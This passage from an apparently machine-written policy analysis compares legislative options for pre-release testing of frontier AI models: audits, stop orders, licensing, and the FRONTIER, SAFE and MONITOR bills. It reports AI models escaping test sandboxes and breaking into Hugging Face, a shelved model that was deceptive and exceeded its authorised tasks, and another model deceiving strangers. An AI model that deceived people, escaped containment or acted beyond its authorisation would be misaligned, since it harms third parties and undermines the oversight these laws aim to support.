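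An auditor who starts on 31 December has one month before the board meets, which is enough for a quick AAL-1 review but not for AAL-2. The directors may therefore begin with little more than the company's own account. The deadline also sets no requirements for the auditor's access or qualifications, or for publishing the findings, so a company could meet it by signing a very narrow contract.

### Whether there are enough evaluators

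Opponents of compulsory outside checks can argue that too few people are qualified to do them. Chiodo says an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. For a frontier model, the audit team would need specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biology, many of whom could also work for the developers.

Supporters reply that a mandate would increase the supply of evaluators, because few firms will train them for a market that depends on voluntary invitations, but more will if the law guarantees customers every year. Some potential suppliers already exist outside the small safety groups. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations focus on performance and omit, for example, how often a model creates software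 vulnerabilities.

A rough calculation suggests that the staffing and cost of a light mandate are manageable. Suppose eight developers each need an annual AAL-2 audit, and each audit takes ten people four months. One team can complete three audits a year, so three teams, or 30 people, could do them all. If 24 major models a year also needed an outside test by five people for a month, that would add 120 person-months of work, enough for ten full-time testers. At about $1 million each, the eight audits would cost roughly $8 million a year.

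The main shortage is of people who are both expert and independent. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, which would temporarily exclude some of the best-qualified candidates. Demand will also be uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI both released major models in November 2026, and a tester busy with one cannot easily take on the other. Strict independence rules and short deadlines therefore make the shortage worse, even if each is sensible on its own.

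Legislators can ease the shortage of evaluators by giving firms time to prepare. Illinois passed its law almost 18 months before the first audits are due, while the companies in the accord gave themselves four weeks to find an auditor after agreeing on the date. The EU's Code instead exempts a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. That exemption is reasonable at first, but it should narrow as more evaluators become available, or developers will have little reason to help the market grow.

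Developers could also share a single testing body. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea comes from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate their own industry. One shared body would need fewer specialists than several competing ones, but its independence would depend on who appointed its leaders and controlled its budget.

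Having more auditors would not guarantee good audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise, and they propose an accreditation programme and a public-interest body that could discipline poor auditors. Firms will train people for the work the law requires, so Illinois's law will mainly create a market for compliance auditors. A legislature that wants more people who can judge the quality of the tests will have to require auditors to assess it.

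## What follows a bad result: disclosure, delay or a ban on release

Suppose an auditor finds the test attempt that Larkfield left out of its system card. The model completed all 20 steps of the simulated hospital attack once in 20 attempts, which puts it above the company's own threshold for a dangerous capability. Depending on the law, Larkfield might only have to publish the result, or it might have to keep the model off the market until an official approves it.

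### Five rules applied to one result

The lightest rule requires only disclosure. Larkfield reports the completed attack in its system card and can sell the model the same morning. Some customers may hesitate, but no official has to approve the release.

California's SB 53 goes a little further by holding Larkfield to its own safety framework. Suppose Larkfield promises in that framework not to sell any model above the threshold until ten specialists have tried and failed to break its safeguards. Larkfield could then be fined for releasing the model earlier, but it can also change the promise.

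If the law bans releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have, the company no longer sets its own limit. Larkfield could still release its model without permission, but a court could later rule that the risk was unreasonable. Its lawyers would have to judge whether one success in 20 attempts against an undefended network is an unreasonable risk, with no earlier case to guide them.

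Under a stop-order rule, Larkfield can release the model unless an official steps in. The European Commission already has this power, and several federal proposals from 2026 would give it to the US Secretary of Commerce.

Under licensing, by contrast, Larkfield can't release the model until an official approves it. A licence can rest on the same tests and standard as a stop order, but slow officials hold up harmless models under licensing, whereas under a stop-order rule they let dangerous ones be released. The effect of delay matters in the United States because CAISI has little money and no permanent head.

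A rough example shows how much more licensing can delay harmless models than stop orders do. Suppose developers release 24 major models a year and one is too dangerous to sell. If a licensing office takes four weeks to review each model, it delays the 23 harmless ones by a total of 644 days. If an official with the power to issue stop orders halts the dangerous model and wrongly halts one other for 45 days, the total delay to harmless models is 45 days. The comparison assumes that the official spots the dangerous model in time, which licensing is supposed to guarantee.

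### Where a rule stops being light touch

Supporters normally call a rule light touch if it binds few firms, lets them choose the method and needs no prior government approval. Licensing fails the last condition by definition. Disclosure rules and a duty on firms to follow their own safety frameworks meet all three, so the dispute is over whether stop orders and bans on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk also count as light touch.

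Opponents can argue that a power to stop a release is a burden even if nobody uses it. A company about to spend $500 million on a training run and its lenders have to allow for the chance that an official will block the finished model. The company may add months to its schedule or drop a useful feature to avoid a dispute with the regulator.

Supporters answer that a company with good results loses very little, and that a careless company can ignore its own tests if bad results have no consequences. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, Republican Representative Celeste Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

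A practical test of whether a rule is light-touch is whether a developer with a clean result has to wait for anyone before releasing its model. Under a stop-order rule it doesn't, so the rule can still be fairly light. The rule gets heavier as the standard for issuing an order gets vaguer, because a company that can't tell whether an order is likely will wait for reassurance anyway. The wording of that standard therefore matters about as much as the power to issue orders.

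### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's models. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from early June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group had complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, calls the new bill the first introduced in Congress that would let someone turn off a frontier model.

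The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) first requires the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an independent verification organisation. This assessor, licensed by the Commerce Department, decides whether the company's safeguards are adequate. They count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

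A valuable model can meet that standard even if it could cause a disaster. Suppose a model produces $2 billion of benefits a year and has a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the model passes easily. The company and its customers receive most of the benefits, while much of the loss would fall on people who never used the model.

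If the assessor finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. If the assessor concludes that a model poses an *imminent catastrophic risk*, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary can issue an emergency order against any frontier developer, including those too small to need an assessor. An order can suspend a model's development, its release or its use inside the company. A much narrower order can cut off one group of customers or allow access only with a particular safeguard. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned versions and later models that the company trains largely on the suspended model's outputs.

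The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause harm on the scale set in California's law. On a literal reading, the Secretary has to show only that such a risk exists or soon will, not that an attack is on its way. An evaluation before release could therefore be enough evidence. A company would certainly argue that "imminent" means more than that, and the text leaves room for the argument.

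Larkfield's result was bad by the company's own standard, but it would probably not justify a federal order by itself. The model took over one simulated hospital that nobody was defending. The Secretary would need evidence that the same ability works against defended networks and could injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Suppose the evidence is stronger and the Secretary serves a provisional order on Larkfield on 1 March 2027, with the bill already in force. Larkfield would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. The timetable would then be:

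- By 11 March, Larkfield can ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order.
- By 10 April, the Secretary must decide the outcome of the hearing.
- By 15 April, the provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which requires a written finding.
- By 14 July, a final order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding on the facts at that time.

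Larkfield could apply at any stage to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. Larkfield could not ask a judge to review the provisional order until there was a final order, except on constitutional grounds. If the model would bring in an extra $2 billion a year, 45 days off the market would cost Larkfield up to $247 million, and the full four and a half months up to $740 million.

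Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, more than the roughly $5.5 million a day that the same model brings in. A model that brings in more than $3.65 billion a year would earn more than the maximum fine, so the criminal penalty is important. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill's weakness is at the start of this process. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, only about five companies would need an assessor, and the assessor's referral is the only report that must reach the Secretary. The Secretary would not have to act on it. The official running the system would have no fixed term, no power to demand documents and no funding from the bill. A future Secretary who disliked regulation could legally leave the emergency power unused.

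The reporting duty, however, is much stronger than California's. A developer that lost control of a model would have to report it within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's loss-of-control category applies only if someone is killed or injured. The July break-in would very likely have qualified, but the report would have gone to the new official who runs the system, who would have had no duty to pass it on to the Secretary. The damage was also far below the threshold for an emergency order, so the Secretary could not have stopped the prototype unless other evidence showed a greater danger.

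### The stronger bills of December

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger proposals appeared in early December. Hashim and colleagues find that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system and would let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

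The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, internal or external. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Even a company with good results would have to wait for the evaluators to finish. This makes the bill more restrictive than an emergency power, but it would not require a licence for each release.

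SAFE would also regulate earlier stages of development than any other proposal. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how much the company puts into building them, and it could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A bad result could then slow development of the next model as well as delay release of the finished one. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

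The government would need many more evaluators for this. If it placed five in each of eight companies at $250,000 a year each, their pay alone would use up CAISI's current budget of $10 million. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, which would leave time to recruit. But the Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, and for more than a year could stop a model without the standards and inspectors that are supposed to inform the decision.

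Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the December proposals that openly creates licensing. Companies would need approval to release an advanced model, although independent verification organisations would do the testing. In September, Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and said that only legislation could require them everywhere (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). His December bill goes well beyond monitoring, but in his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, he describes it as "commonsense regulations".

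### Other drafts and the fate of state laws

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Most do not deal with dangerous test results, but a few other proposals do.

Senate negotiators worked on a draft that would combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. SB 1047's final text contained the same kind of duty, under which a court judges the company's conduct afterwards. Under the Senate draft, a company could therefore face a stop order before a disaster and a lawsuit after one. In exchange, companies would no longer have to follow different AI rules in each state.

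Anthropic privately offered lawmakers its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a power to block a model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the July FRONTIER Act, and only if that risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The Act covers more sources of harm, including chemical and nuclear weapons.

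Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Anthropic has an obvious interest in narrow limits, because the government has already made it suspend access to a model. That interest doesn't make the limits wrong, and a company that has been through an informal suspension may have a good idea of which protections were missing.

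The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has also prepared a draft. The institute wants the government to set binding safety standards and states to remain free to go further. Another proposal would have given a new AI Safety Board 45 days of access to models, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Access alone would not have stopped a release, but if the 45 days had to pass first, every covered model would have faced a delay as long as a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, whatever its test results.

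| Proposal | Power after a bad result | Effect on state laws | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Introduced 23 July; sent to two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Government can block dangerous models | Leaves stronger laws in place | Obernolte has not formally joined |
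| SAFE AI Act | Secretary can block release; CAISI can slow development | Leaves stronger laws in place | Discussion draft, 2 December |
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Leaves stronger laws in place | Announced 3 December |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Government can block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation in September |
| Anthropic's draft | Government can block only for specified imminent risks | Overrides some state AI laws | Offered to lawmakers privately |

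The treatment of state laws has changed quickly. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the July bill's override was aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The override covered transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Read literally, it would have displaced those disclosure laws but would not clearly have prevented a state from enacting a ban on unreasonably risky releases like the one in SB 1047.

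It also carried a risk the sponsors probably didn't intend. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that nothing in the bill tied the override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, states still couldn't enforce their own, and developers could end up with no disclosure duty. The December proposals avoid this problem by leaving stronger state laws in force.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the July bill since its referral to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard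 Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

SAFE is the only one of the three current proposals with sponsors from both parties, and its sponsors published the text only on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. All bills that have not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

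### When developers and officials have stopped a model

While Congress debated, companies and the administration had to deal with worrying models under existing rules. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

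OpenAI made this decision on its own evidence and by its own standards, and no American law required it. Under SB 53, the company could have published the results and released the model, as long as its own framework allowed the release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks for a newer model.

The decision looks odd beside the release of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, since OpenAI had rated that model at its highest level of danger for cyberattacks. The two models were probably treated differently because their bad results were of different kinds. A company can put filters and access limits around a model that is too good at hacking. Filters are much less help with a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions, because it does so during permitted work. A law that attached the same consequence to every bad result would not account for this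 difference.

Two months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. As in the earlier case, the company chose the standard and will decide when it has met it.

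The government made the decision in the remaining case. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409 can't have supplied the authority, because reviews under it are voluntary. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to send Congress the order and its preliminary basis within three days, and Anthropic could have demanded a hearing and seen the evidence.

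These cases differ most in what a company can do if it disagrees. OpenAI and Anthropic can reverse their own decisions. A company that receives a government demand without a clear procedure must either obey or oppose officials who have many other powers over it. Even a strict statute could therefore protect developers better than they are protected now, by setting out a clear procedure.

### Whether a power to block turns into licensing

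The main objection to stop orders is that they become licensing in practice. An order could keep a company's new model off the market for 45 days, with almost no chance of reaching a judge in that time, so the company has a strong reason to ask the Commerce Department beforehand whether it objects. Officials have little reason to answer quickly, since people will blame them more for a disaster they allowed than for a safe model they delayed. If enough companies ask first, releasing a model without an answer starts to look reckless.

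The July FRONTIER Act makes this worry fairly realistic. An official could threaten the developer of the $2 billion model with a provisional order that would cost it up to $247 million. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might never hear of an order that lapsed after 45 days. Congress would hear of that order, but if the developer gave in to the threat before any order was issued, neither Congress nor the public would necessarily find out.

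Events in 2026 complicate the objection. Congress has not given the government power to block frontier models, and the president's order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, yet Hashim and colleagues regard the administration's approach as licensing in effect. Leaving a blocking power out of a bill doesn't prevent informal licensing and may encourage it, because officials worried about a model will look for another way to stop it.

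The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with this by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge in court any other action taken for that reason. This is probably the bill's most valuable protection for companies, but officials could give a different reason, such as a trade rule or a contract dispute, and the developer would then have to prove the real one.

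Congress could reduce the pressure further with few drawbacks. It could let a judge review a provisional order within days, and require officials to publish every order and log each informal request to delay a release. Companies would still ask for reassurance, but they would have less to fear from releasing a model without it.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, although no law barred its release. Supporters of stronger powers therefore go too far when they say that tests without consequences change nothing. They have a much better case if they claim only that some developers might ignore bad results. A developer with the same results but less money, or with a rival about to overtake it, might have released the model anyway, and no state law in force would have let an official stop it. A mandate has to be written with that developer in mind, because careful companies will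 often hold back a bad model without one.

A narrow stop order with quick access to a court seems a better way to deal with that company than requiring approval for every release. It leaves alone developers whose results are clean and gives officials a lawful way to act on a serious warning. It works only if someone reads the results in time, so developers must be required to send them to the government before release, as they are under the EU's Code of Practice but not under California's law.

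Open-weight models are the hardest case for this approach, because regulators cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A short compulsory wait before publishing the weights of the most capable models would give officials time to read the results. It would also delay open-weight developers whose results were good, while their competitors with closed models would not have to wait.

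## Whether evaluation requirements have made releases safer

Nobody has yet measured whether a legal duty to evaluate AI models makes their release safer. Researchers have measured things that should lead to safer releases, such as whether companies keep their promises and whether outside testers find flaws that developers then fix. Good results on those measures are encouraging, but a company can follow every rule and still release a dangerous model, and a careless company can avoid causing harm for years by luck. The laws are also very new. California's has applied for eleven months, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's requirements for only four.

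### Conduct under voluntary promises

Before the laws, developers risked only their reputations if they broke their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public information to score companies on the promises they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

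These scores partly measure how much a company discloses. A firm that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would have received little credit. The promises were also often too vague to tell what keeping them required. The study had no comparable group of companies that had promised nothing, so OpenAI might have done the same things without making any commitment. The study's most useful finding is that the White House collected the promises in public but gave nobody the job of checking them. The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 also began with nobody assigned to check it.

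Safety frameworks were supposed to make the promises more specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, so most companies could have improved a lot by copying their peers. In risk analysis and evaluation, the part closest to pre-release testing, that hypothetical company would have reached only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

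The criteria follow an earlier proposal by one of the graders, and they compare a new field with industries that have had decades of practice, so low scores were likely. The grades also cover only what the documents promise, so a company that tests carefully but writes briefly would do badly. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a serious step or will take it "as appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues found that such vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. This criticism matters more for the law than the low scores do, because a law that holds companies to their own frameworks has the same problem.

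Companies also change these documents, usually to promise less. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the material changes (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%), someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would not learn both which commitment had changed and in which direction. This share was higher for weakenings (70%) than for strengthenings (52%). The overall figure drops to 30% if the account only has to mention the commitment or the group it belongs to.

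An AI system did much of the first classification, and no other person independently repeated Zhu's work, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A weaker promise also doesn't always make a model more dangerous, since a company may sensibly drop a test that has become too easy. But a separate assessment of nine companies, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger limits, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, which is a reason to treat its grades cautiously, but the changes are in the companies' published documents.

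This is good evidence that voluntary promises are not dependable. It is weaker evidence for the laws that replaced them, because California also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and a reason within 30 days. The company doesn't have to list what it changed. Zhu recommends requiring such a list, which can help a lot, as it did when Anthropic made five material changes to a framework with 61 commitments. Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing all five, but someone who read only its written summaries would have missed two.

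### The first year of compulsory disclosure

Companies responded to the new laws with new documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI still treats its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing severe risks. The new document sets out risk tiers for the same four dangers that every signatory to the Code must consider, including loss of control, so the law very probably changed what OpenAI promised to assess.

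It is less clear that the law changed what OpenAI published about its models. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, complained in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier in any of the four categories. Three violations could cost it at most $3 million. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and its system cards did rate the models under its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control.

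The GPT-6 Astra card includes tests of deception and of contact between agents, both of which are relevant to loss of control. But the cards give no overall conclusion based on criteria that OpenAI had set in advance, so readers have the test results but can't tell how dangerous OpenAI thought the model was.

The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against deception and sabotage in such models, and the Midas Project said the company had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI called the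 wording of its own framework ambiguous and had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

This dispute shows an effect of SB 53. Before 2026, a company that departed from its framework risked only criticism, whereas now it has to defend its reading of the framework legally. But OpenAI explained its reading in the report it released with the model, so nobody outside the company could challenge it until the model was on sale.

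Enforcement has been slow, or at least not publicly visible. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building an AI accountability programme in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), but the case he was pursuing then concerned sexualised images rather than catastrophic risk. His office would not confirm or deny that it was looking into GPT-5.3-Codex. Neither of the Midas Project's complaints is known to have led to a fine.

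Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Yet the break-in did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the incident below the law's threshold, and KQED explained that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED soon after the incident that the law was still strong, but by September he was saying that Newsom should have signed the original, broader bill.

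The gap also makes the law harder to judge. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping from a test environment. Google, Meta and xAI may have had no such escapes, or they may not have disclosed them. Ranking companies by known incidents would therefore favor those that don't disclose theirs.

The most direct check would be to compare system cards from before and after January 2026, counting how many gave the testing budget, the version tested and any unfavourable results. No such systematic comparison appears to exist. It would have to account for the trend before the law. Zhu cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular academic scoring of what developers disclose, which found that transparency had been declining after an early improvement. If system cards were only as detailed in 2026 as in 2025, the law could still have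 stopped a decline. The models also became more dangerous over the same period, which gave companies more to report regardless of the law.

Some of the new paperwork is hard to check. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and published a list of changes covering its four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. It has withdrawn the first three versions from its website, so readers can't check the list against the original texts. Requiring companies to keep old versions online would take them almost no effort.

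*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that SB 53's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. On that view, the law has begun to work, because outsiders can now compare each release with a binding text. The paper also says that California still needs stronger outside evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These criticisms deserve more weight because several contributors also worked on the California report that first proposed the approach, and so are sympathetic to it.

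Outsiders know even less about the first year in Europe, because developers send their Model Reports to the AI Office privately and the Commission prefers to settle problems privately too. They can't tell whether the Commission has persuaded companies to run better tests or left the reports unread. The Commission could publish how many reports arrived on time and how many it sent back without revealing anything about a particular model.

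### Flaws that outside testers found and developers fixed

The best direct evidence that evaluations make models safer is that developers have fixed problems that testers found. In September 2025, OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were harmless. CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and could then control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

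UK AISI worked on the same product's protections against biological misuse, and later on GPT-5's. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to engineering changes. Anthropic gave both institutes access to early versions of its safeguards, and rebuilt part of the system because of one of the attacks they found.

In each case, an outside team found something the developer's staff had missed, and users got a safer product. But the timing weakens the case for testing before release. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but it found the two flaws after OpenAI had released the product. If a rule had ended testing on release day, CAISI would not have found them.

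Developers also choose which of these cases to publicise, and they have more reason to describe a flaw they fixed in a day than one they decided to leave. Without the total number of flaws testers reported, nobody can calculate what share the companies fixed. And when a company blocks one way around a safeguard, attackers may soon find another.

Anthropic's audits before the release of Mythos 5 did not reveal how readily the model would deceive strangers. UK AISI discovered this by accident in July 2026. On balance, pre-release testing catches some serious problems and misses others, and outside testers add something the developer's own staff do not.

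We can learn little from this about a legal mandate, because CAISI and UK AISI were working under voluntary agreements. The evidence supports a law that requires outside testing, as the EU's Code largely does, much more than one like California's, which lets a company report that no outsider took part. But compulsory testing might not work as well, because the companies that invited these testers wanted to find problems, and a company that only wanted to satisfy a regulator could give testers less time and fewer documents.

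### Evidence from other industries

Tests have been mandatory in other industries for decades, so their effects are easier to measure there. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies, and say that letting companies check their own work has a poor record elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues found that regulators of consumer products and energy do well to use the industry's expertise if someone independent also verifies its claims.

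Car crash ratings are the closest match to a disclosure law. American officials buy new cars, crash them and publish the scores, but a manufacturer can keep selling a car that scores badly as long as it meets the minimum safety standards. In 1994, Charles Kahane of the US road-safety agency studied real head-on collisions between cars of similar weight and found that drivers of cars with good scores had a 20–25% lower risk of death than drivers of cars with poor ones. The scores therefore reflected real differences in safety, although the cars that scored well may also have had other advantages.

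Manufacturers also learned to pass the specific test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began testing how cars withstand a crash to the front corner on the driver's side. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did equally well. AI developers can similarly train a model to do well on a known evaluation without making it as safe in situations the evaluation doesn't cover.

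The comparison fails because car accidents are common. Kahane could check the ratings against hundreds of deaths, but there has been no AI catastrophe against which to check a threshold for biological weapons. Cars also usually behave the same way in tests as on the road. Volkswagen's were an exception, because their software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. The difference came to light when researchers measured the cars on ordinary roads.

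Bank stress tests estimate whether a bank would survive a hypothetical recession. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Over the next several years, the large banks' main measure of capital rose from 5.5% of their risk-weighted assets to more than 12%. Regulators tightened the general capital rules during the same period, so the tests account for only part of the increase.

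The bank stress tests depended heavily on the scenario. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its investments. It had grown so quickly that its first full stress test was not due until 2024. Even if it had been tested earlier, it might well have passed, because the Federal Reserve's main scenarios at the time assumed that rates would fall. AI evaluators can make the same mistake by choosing the wrong threat model. But bank regulators can build scenarios from long records of past losses, and a bank that fails a stress test can fix the problem by raising a known amount of money, while a developer whose model deceives people has no equivalent remedy.

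The clearest example of officials stopping a harmful product comes from drug regulation. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. A company could then sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected, so the rule was closer to a stop order than to modern licensing. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept objecting that the safety evidence was incomplete. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but the FDA counted only 17 in the United States. The company had also sent some 2.5 million tablets to American doctors as research samples, so blocking sales did not protect people from use before release.

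Congress responded in 1962 by requiring proof that drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules during the 1960s, and found that the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. The rules therefore probably caused some of the American decline, while other factors caused much of it.

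Drug regulators can rely on trials in which patients take the drug and doctors record who gets better, but nobody can run an equivalent trial for a catastrophe. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas developers keep training an AI model and users can give it new tools.

A regulator that relies on the maker may not learn about dangers the maker has found, as happened in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification work. A new system could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, although some of the employees who acted on the agency's behalf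 knew. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

The two crashes show that a company can withhold a bad test result even under a strict regulator. They do not prove that delegation fails, because flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA delegated work to manufacturers. If anything, the comparison makes the AI laws look stronger than they are. The FAA wrote the safety standards, made the final decision and could ground every aircraft after a crash. Under SB 53, the developer chooses the standard and decides whether to release the model, and officials have no power to order it withdrawn.

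Evidence from these industries is strongest for tests that someone other than the maker runs or checks, with results that researchers can later compare with real accidents, and weakest for tests that a company designs and judges itself, which are the kind that the lightest AI mandates require.

### Developers beyond a law's reach

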